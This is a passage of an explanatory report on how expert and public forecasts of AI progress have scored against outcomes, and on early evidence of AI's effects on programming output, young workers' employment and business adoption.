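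Grace and colleagues also asked the question in two ways. Some researchers named the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, and others gave the chance that it would happen by a given year. The second form tended to produce later forecasts. For instance, a researcher might name 2045 as the year when the chance reaches 50%, but say 30% when asked about the chance by 2045, which implies that it reaches 50% some years later. These answers contradict each other, and neither form is clearly the right one. Anyone who cites a single date from such a survey should therefore also give the question that the researchers answered.

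### Two axes instead of three speeds

In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, published a survey that used different dimensions. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses from CFR members and people at allied institutes abroad. Of those who gave their location, 84% were based in North America.

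CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked respondents to place the world of 2035 on two sliders. The first measured how many actors can build the most advanced AI, from two or three to dozens. The second measured how fragmented the rules are, from common, enforced international rules to a separate framework in each major country. Combining the two sliders gives four possible worlds, such as "Contested Hegemony", in which few actors can build advanced AI and the rules are fragmented.

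Over 80% of respondents expected international rules to be closer to fragmented than coherent, and answers to that question formed one broad cluster. Answers about how many actors could build advanced AI formed two clusters, with 46% of respondents on the side with few actors and 54% on the side with many. Only 10% put the slider between 40 and 60 on its 100-point scale. Age accounts for some of the split, since 61% of those aged 35 to 49 expected few actors, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over.

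CFR suggests that one group expects better AI to keep requiring enormous amounts of data and computing power, which few can afford, while the other expects breakthroughs that make it cheap. Brandt and Segal also mention that respondents may have understood the question differently. The questionnaire defined the frontier as advancing over time, but some people may have had today's systems in mind. By 2035, dozens of countries might be able to build systems as good as today's best, while only two could build the best of that year.

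A slider, like a poll that allows one answer, can't show how many futures each person considered. Someone who thinks both ends are plausible and the middle is unlikely can't express that with a slider. Respondents also rated their confidence in their estimates, and Brandt and Segal found a good deal of humility, which suggests that many could imagine being wrong.

The two surveys divide the future along different dimensions. CFR's four worlds don't distinguish modest AI from AI that outperforms people at most work, and a world with two AI powers could fall under the same speed as one with dozens. Someone who read only one of the surveys could easily mistake its dimensions for the main ways the future might vary.

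### Are the experts narrow, or only the summaries?

The economists' forecasts span a wider range than the headline figures suggest. Their median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for growth in 2045–49 were 0.4% and 5.0% overall, and 1.0% and 7.0% with rapid progress. The usual summary, "2.5%", omits these ranges. Medians can also make groups look more certain than their members are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of the longest software tasks, measured in human working time, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, but they don't show how wide each person's range was.

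Karger and colleagues did some of the narrowing in their analysis. When they combined the distributions, they capped annual growth at 10% to keep a few extreme forecasts from dominating the variance. The cap was sensible for that purpose, but some AI experts had forecast growth well above it. In the rapid scenario, the median of the AI experts' 90th-percentile forecasts for 2045–49 was 9.3%, just below the cap.

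The experts' forecasts may still be too narrow. Growth of 30% a year is far outside the range that a typical economist gave even for rapid progress, and nobody can yet check whether forecasts for 2050 are well calibrated. Some respondents did look beyond the scenarios they were given, though. In written comments, economists raised the possibility of war, social collapse and human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some respondents with the highest growth forecasts wondered whether economic activity in outer space would count towards American GDP, or whether the United States would still exist.

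## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Nobody can score forecasts for 2050 yet, but enough shorter-range forecasts have come due to show whether people expected too much or too little of AI. A forecast is useful for this only if someone stated it in advance and the outcome is now known. That rules out most predictions about artificial general intelligence, even those that now look wrong. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes that date as no longer plausible, but the forecast can't be scored yet because the technology hasn't arrived.

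In his newsletter article *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd has a stake in this conclusion, because some of the forecasts he scored were his own and he had argued in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence by 2030 was a serious possibility.

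Most of the scored forecasts by groups come from a 2022 tournament, a survey about 2025, and LEAP, the monthly expert panel. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 superforecasters and specialists between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The AI Digest website ran the survey around the end of 2024, asking 421 people what would happen in 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results.

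| Made | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% chance that AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Reached in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Late 2024 | 2025 survey | 40% on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40.7% | Close |
| Late 2024 | 2025 survey | 1.1 on RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.13 | Close |
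| Late 2024 | 2025 survey | 60% on OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Late 2024 | 2025 survey | 62% on Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 82% | Too slow |
| Late 2024 | 2025 survey | 88% on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Late 2024 | 2025 survey | $16 billion annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Late 2024 | 2025 survey | 2% of Americans name technology as the top national problem | 0.625% | Too high |
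| December 2024 | AI researchers | AI solves a famous unsolved mathematics problem in about 2054 | Apparently by 2026 | Too slow |
| Late 2025 | LEAP experts | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult programming) in 2026 | At least 33% | Too slow |

### Test scores

In 2022, tournament participants greatly underestimated how well language models would perform. Besides the olympiad, they forecast scores on three tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the participants assigned to the actual results.

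| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results were not independent, because one improvement in language models could raise every score. The four misses may therefore be one large surprise. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the specialists' probabilities a chance of about 1 in 500.

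The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among specialists. General pessimism about technology therefore can't explain their low forecasts for AI.

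Todd's ranking of the groups fits the four AI questions, but across all 38 questions the superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The order also varies between questions. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked LEAP's members when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030, though the question is still unresolved.

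People who forecast 2025 did much better on tests, but they were an unusual group. AI Digest had recruited them mostly through its newsletter and the social network X, and half of them expected AI to beat people at every task by 2030. Timing also helped their forecasts for FrontierMath. The best score was 2% until OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey, with a reported score of 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3 had already passed the earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 forecasters on the leaderboard answered after the announcement. So the median forecast of 40%, which was almost exactly right, came mostly from people who already knew about a jump that the others had not predicted.

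Epoch AI read forecasters' written explanations to find out why the Cybench forecasts were 20 points too low. Some had argued that the tasks were hard without extending the trend. Others thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores, because skill at cyberattacks attracts scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, where the forecasts were 7 points too high, some had expected companies to tune their models to a test that often appears in product announcements.

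LEAP's experts answered almost a year later and still underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports their median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard as 14% in 2026, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after they answered. But the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader commenting on the institute's post noted that earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. A model with a true success rate of 14% would have about a 5% chance of solving five or more, and the record is the best score among many models, which makes a lucky result more likely. Todd gives a higher score, 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps from another set of problems, since the test's questions change.

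LEAP's experts saw an even chance that AI would score 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. He describes his forecast as more bullish than most, which is hard to reconcile with the experts' 55% unless they expected a very large jump in 2027. He reports an actual score of 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI had published a corrected version of FrontierMath in June, fixing errors in 42% of the problems, so the latest scores may come from a slightly different test than the one people had in mind in 2025. That could explain part of the gap between the forecasts and the score, but hardly all of it.

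### Unsolved mathematics

The largest apparent miss is in research mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers who had published at leading conferences and in a leading journal. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis. Because the leading AI companies now publish less, the sample probably underrepresented their researchers, who might have given earlier dates.

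The researchers' answers also seem inconsistent. Their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, twelve years before the date for solving one famous problem. Both dates could be right, because a machine could outperform every mathematician and still fail on a problem that has defeated them all. But the gap suggests that the reputation of these problems influenced the answers more than any view about the pace of AI.

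According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), OpenAI said on September 8, 2026 that AI had solved Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians have not yet validated the result. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (November 2026) lists it as "to be confirmed", and Todd writes that formal validation could take several years. He also writes that AI had solved hundreds more important open problems by October, but the *Economist* article he links to attributes that claim to OpenAI.

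The 2054 forecast looks far too late even if the Navier–Stokes proof fails. AI had already disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Whether it counts as the event the survey asked about depends on how famous the problem has to be.

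The rules for resolving a forecasting question can change when it resolves by years. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, requires an AI system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. A correct proof announced in 2026 might therefore not count until 2028 or later. In June 2026 the median of the question's 17 forecasters was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". If his question has a similar rule, it could still resolve as "no", even though he would have been wrong about what AI can do.

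Sceptics have a mixed record here too. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Todd notes that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this prediction "pure fantasy". But Marcus also predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four tasks from a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. *2025 in AI predictions* marks that forecast as correct.

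### Revenue, risk and public concern

Revenue surprised even people who expected rapid progress. The survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion for the companies' combined revenue, partly based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, far below the $30.4 billion that the companies reached. The outdated starting point therefore explains only a small part of the miss, most of which came from revenue growing to about 4.8 times its earlier level in one year.

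Todd reports a similar result for 2026. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion, may prove too high. LEAP's members also mostly expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the outcome at 5.7%. The panel's baseline for AI-assisted work turned out to be uncertain, so it is less clear that this forecast was too low.

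The survey's median forecast overestimated how much public concern would grow. In late 2024, about 0.4% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast implied that this share would rise fivefold in a year, to about 2%, and some respondents expected more than 5% because they thought job losses and safety fears would attract attention. The share rose by only about half, to about 0.6%. People who follow AI closely may assume that others will soon worry about it as much as they do.

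The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI's models crossed all three thresholds. A standard measure, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between each probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and averages them:

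(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

The median respondent did slightly worse than someone who answered 50% every time, which would score 0.25 (lower is better). Three events are too few to judge skill, and the result depends on OpenAI's own criteria. Most of the error comes from the second question, on which respondents doubted that a model could give useful help to people with only basic training in biology.

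### Outcomes outside the stated range

Comparing median forecasts with outcomes shows whether people guessed too high or too low. Testing whether they considered too narrow a range requires counting how often outcomes fell outside their intervals, and reviews of AI forecasts seldom publish such counts. Todd published one for his own five formal forecasts. Three outcomes fell within his intervals, and his forecasts for the other two, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low.

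He doesn't say what probability these intervals were meant to cover. If they run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as LEAP's usually do, they should contain the outcome half the time, and three out of five would be good calibration. If he meant 80% intervals, about four of the five should have contained the outcome. Five forecasts are too few to show whether the intervals were well calibrated, but both misses were in the same direction.

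The review was also early, since Todd wrote it in October 2026, when his forecasts of revenue and of METR's time horizon (the length of software task that AI can complete) still had two months to run. A record score can't fall, so events can prove a low forecast wrong long before its deadline, but they can't prove a high one wrong until the deadline arrives. A review of unfinished forecasts will therefore tend to find more people who underestimated progress.

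The 2022 tournament doesn't have this problem, because its questions had resolved. If the published probabilities refer to AI doing at least as well as it did, three of the four results were above the top of the superforecasters' 80% intervals, and one, the olympiad, was above the top of the specialists'. For well-calibrated forecasters, a result should land above the interval on about one question in ten, so the superforecasters' ranges were probably too narrow as well as too low. Laboratory studies had also found overly narrow intervals on many subjects, but the errors in those studies could fall on either side.

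In each of five fields, *Hurtling through 2026* gave AI about an 80% chance of doing an easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one. If the forecasts were well calibrated, AI would do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. If AI did nearly all of both, the forecasts were too low, and if it did few of either, they were too high. If it did several of the harder tasks but failed at several of the easier ones, the range was too narrow. Scoring the forecasts still requires someone to decide what counts as doing the task. The author first thought that a prediction about mathematics journals had clearly come true, but later found it more ambiguous.

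### Starting from low scores

Todd traces some of his own low forecasts to arithmetic. He had not fully appreciated that an increase from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as one from 10% to about 20%. People who see a score rise by two points tend to add two more for the next period. A better scale for many tests is the log-odds of the score *p*:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The log-odds of 2% are −3.89 and those of 4% are −3.18, a rise of 0.71. Adding 0.71 to the log-odds of 10% (−2.20) gives −1.48, or about 18.5%. Todd gives the rounder figure of 20%. The table continues both methods from the same two scores.

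| Period | Adding 2 points each time | Adding 0.71 to the log-odds each time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 26% |
| 5 | 12% | 42% |
| 6 | 14% | 60% |
| 7 | 16% | 75% |

Many tests contain a few easy problems, many of middling difficulty and a few very hard ones. A weak model solves only the easy ones. As models improve steadily, their scores rise quickly through the middle of the range, where a small gain in ability lets them solve many more problems, and then slowly on the hardest ones. Scores therefore follow an S-shaped curve like the one for adoption, and forecasts that extend recent gains in a straight line are too high near the top. This is consistent with SWE-bench Verified, where scores were already at 72% after o3 and forecasters expected too much, although one test is little evidence.

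FrontierMath shows the limits of this explanation. A forecaster at the end of 2025 could have extended the year's progress by another year from either of two starting points. Measured from 2%, the score before o3, the log-odds rose by 3.5 in 2025, and the same rise again gives 96% at the end of 2026. Measured from o3's 24%, the log-odds rose by only 0.8, which leads to 60%. Extending the rise from 24% in percentage points instead gives 57%. The choice between log-odds and percentage points matters a great deal when scores are near zero, but in the middle of the range the starting point matters far more.

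Todd's second reason is that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older, slower trend, and he often forecast a value halfway between the two. That is a reasonable point forecast under such uncertainty. But if each trend is about equally likely, the outcome will probably be well above or below the halfway value, so the interval has to be wide enough to include both possibilities.

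### Company leaders and AI 2027

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* tested the most generous reading, that he meant only code at Anthropic, and concluded that the 90% forecast was still not true after seven months. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of its merged code in May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast. On that reading, Amodei was right about the trend but expected it to happen too soon. *2025 in AI predictions* rejects the measure because the number of lines AI writes shows little about how much of the work it does.

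Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, predicted in April 2025 that AI employees with their own memories, job roles and login details would be working inside large companies within a year. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* (2026) called the prediction "dead wrong" on its anniversary. Clinton had meant it partly as a warning to security staff.

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is an anonymous website that follows 12 predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five of them and marked four as missed. The four were Amodei's, Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would become obsolete. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, came true. The site picks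 the loudest predictions it can find, so their 20% success rate doesn't describe forecasts in general.

Todd advises reading "six months" from a company leader as six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code roughly fits that rule, but how much the error matters depends on who is using the forecast. A year's delay makes little difference to someone planning for the 2030s, but a manager who stops hiring programmers because of a six-month forecast may be short of staff for a year.

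Forecasters can also keep pushing back a predicted date. A commenter under Todd's earlier article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, wrote that Amodei had predicted something much like artificial general intelligence in two to three years, and 20 months later was still giving the same two to three years. The commenter compared this with Musk, who had promised fully self-driving cars within about a year almost every year since 2015. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", a margin almost as long as a forecast of two to three years. According to Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026), he said in January 2026 that AI might do everything software engineers do within six to 12 months, a window that closes in January 2027.

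AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, was also somewhat too fast overall. Todd cites the AI Futures Project's own assessment that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen between about March 2028 and January 2029. This assumes a constant ratio, which is doubtful because progress in the scenario speeds up sharply in 2027. The authors' median dates were later than the scenario's, so the delay doesn't show that those medians were too early.

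The scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Reuters, citing a single source, had reported more than $65 billion by the end of July.

The scenario's authors and their colleagues scored fairly well in the 2025 survey. Among 413 forecasters, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, although the project named only staff who had agreed to share their results. They expected Cybench scores to rise faster, and public concern to rise more slowly, than most people expected. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench, in each case because they forecast scores that were too high.

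Accuracy over one year is weak evidence of accuracy over ten years. Respondents who expected AI to outperform people at everything by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions was also almost unrelated to participants' views on the risk of human extinction.

### What the questions leave out

Whether forecasters seem to underestimate or overestimate AI progress depends on which questions they are asked. People usually ask about tests that models still do badly on but have begun to improve at, since a test with flat or perfect scores is uninteresting. A score that starts at 2% has much more room to beat expectations than to fall short of them. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of AI questions from a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the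 growth of computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

Simple rules also did surprisingly well in the 2022 tournament. Individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical person's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. People who expected too little of AI had therefore missed a fast change among questions where most things changed little, and were not generally bad forecasters.

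Test scores can also exaggerate what AI does outside a test. Epoch AI notes that the problems in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research on millions of lines of code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the software tasks used to measure time horizons leave out limited resources, missing information and coordination with others. A different weakness of FrontierMath is that OpenAI paid for it and has access to its problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI keeps back. *Calabi-Yau at 50* describes well-defined research problems as about 90% solvable by AI alone, judging by FrontierMath's hardest tier. On a separate list of 49 previously unsolved problems, AI alone had solved five by autumn 2026, and people working with AI had solved another five. The figure is lower partly because problems join that list only after mathematicians have failed to solve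 them.

The strongest evidence that benchmarks mislead comes from records of real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He found that AI completed much shorter research tasks than AI 2027 or extensions of METR's trend had implied. In OpenAI's data, the length of tasks that AI completed with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted. Four months is a short period, work inside two AI companies may not resemble work elsewhere, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic. But if his finding holds up, a forecast that underestimates AI's performance on a benchmark could still overestimate its performance on the real work the benchmark is meant to represent.

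A fairer trial would start with a long list of measures, including robots, use in hospitals and schools, unsolved problems, and work that AI agents finish without help. Organisers could then draw questions from the list at random, ask forecasters for intervals, and wait until every deadline had passed before scoring them. They would have to keep the measures that did not change, which reviewers are most likely to forget.

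## Economic effects so far, and the record of earlier technologies

Forecasters mostly underestimated AI's test scores, but the boldest claims about jobs and output have so far overestimated its effects. By mid-2026 programmers with AI were writing far more code, and employers may have been hiring fewer young office workers because of AI, but economists had found no widespread job losses. Most predictions about the whole economy can't be judged yet, because their deadlines fall in the 2030s and a technology that takes decades to deliver most of its benefits can look like a failure in its first few years.

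### More code, but not much more software

The best-known evidence that people overrate AI's help comes from a trial by METR. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 programmers complete 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the programmers could use AI. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, so a survey of these programmers would have wrongly shown a large gain.

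The earlier study's sixteen programmers were unusual in knowing their software extremely well, and AI tools have improved since early 2025. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
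| Follow-up, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR calls the new results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which were probably the tasks where it helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Hours were hard to record because people often worked on something else while an AI agent did a task. METR believes AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, by an unknown amount. The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as a description of current tools, although the finding that people misjudged their own speed may well still hold.

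In a later survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers reported a median gain in speed of three times. The median gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The two can differ because people use AI for extra jobs that are quick but not very important, such as building an unnecessary dashboard. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined the claims of seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

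Large samples of actual work give a better idea of what happens to the extra code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because programmers who seemed not to use AI at the time might have been using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

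| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues report a 180% rise in commits but only a 30% rise in releases, so someone arguing that AI has transformed programming can cite the first figure and a sceptic can cite the second. Even the rise in releases overstates the economic gain. More new apps have appeared in online stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four marketplaces they examined. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use,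 which could include some of the most valuable work.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra AI output is a poor substitute for human effort. In a simple version with equal weights, which are invented for this example, output is

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

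If the amount of work that AI speeds up doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If that amount grows to 2.8 times its starting level, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of AI work can't raise output by more than 26%, because people still have to do their part. A hospital that automates its coding of diagnoses could meet the same limit if a clerk has to check every bill. The limit would disappear if AI could also do the checking reliably.

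*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, estimated an even smaller gain. It found that AI was writing about 29% of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States, but that this had raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. Much of what AI writes must therefore replace code that people would have written themselves. The 3.6% average covers both heavy users and people who hardly use AI, so it doesn't contradict the large gains among programmers who adopted agents.

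### Young workers in America and Denmark

The most detailed American evidence on jobs comes from ADP, a payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms present in the data throughout. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do or help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, while employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

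Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore put employment in the exposed jobs 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in less exposed work, so it does not mean that 19% of jobs were lost. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%. The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025.

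Firms widened the gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, and they didn't dismiss young workers in exposed jobs at a higher rate. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace a task, while employment was flat or rising where people use it for assistance. Experienced workers in exposed occupations showed no comparable gap. This pattern fits the idea that AI can do the textbook parts of a job, which employers used to give to beginners, better than the parts people learn from experience.

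But young people in exposed jobs differ from other young workers in ways unrelated to AI. For instance, more of these jobs require a degree. In the researchers' main comparison, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the difference to 9.1 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8.0 points, with a standard error of 5.7, so a true difference of zero is quite possible. Adjusting for graduates may remove the effect of a general slump in demand for them, or it may remove part of AI's effect, because AI is best at the kind of knowledge that degrees certify. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, so a slump in demand for graduates is a less complete explanation.

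The exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update, adds that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and that the researchers can't say how much of it AI caused.

Danish records allow a more direct test, because they show which employers took up AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, such as accounting, customer support and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how chatbot users and non-users had fared before and after ChatGPT. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and their estimates rule out an average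 effect of more than 2% in the first two years.

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations had also fallen in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, which is hard to explain if AI was replacing beginners there. Something else may have caused the decline in both countries, or employers who had not yet adopted AI may have put off hiring because they expected to need fewer people.

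The Danish study compares heavier chatbot use with lighter use, which would hide some of AI's effect. Even at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one for work. Where employers encouraged chatbots, bought them and trained staff, 93% had, but only 28% used them daily. The data also end in December 2024, before programmers began to rely on agents, whereas the American gap kept growing until June 2026. The Danish results are good evidence that chatbots had little early effect on pay, but weaker evidence about later tools.

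Danish workplaces did change in other ways. Most chatbot users who saved time spent it on other tasks, and in workplaces with active AI programmes about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the software produced. Some users moved into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. They were too few to raise average earnings, and their careers may have been advancing already.

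### How many firms use AI

Estimates of adoption differ enormously because researchers count different things.

| Who is counted | Share using AI | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US firms | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| US firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| US workers using generative AI for work | about 41% | November 2025 |
| US firms with at least 250 employees | 40.7% | October 2026 |
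| Graduates of a Goldman Sachs small-business programme | 86% | August 2026 |

The two figures for firms of all sizes come from a Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, and the figure for workers comes from Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. A two-person shop counts as much as Walmart in the 18%, so the weighted figure is a better guide to how many people work somewhere that uses AI. The 86% comes from a survey of 2,473 business owners who had all chosen to join a training programme, so they are hardly typical. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), only 15% of those surveyed had fully integrated AI into their main operations, and 84% of the owners using it said it hadn't changed the size of their workforce.

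The Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks. In November 2025 it changed the question from whether they use AI in producing goods or services to whether they use it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), which explains part of the jump in the published figures at that date. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that, under the new wording, the share of businesses using AI varied between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. It then rose to 24.6% by early October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied based on the Census figures. In healthcare and social assistance it was 27.6%, up from 18.1% in November 2025. The healthcare figure is of some interest to the hospital planner, but it gives a dentist's office the same weight as her whole hospital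 group.

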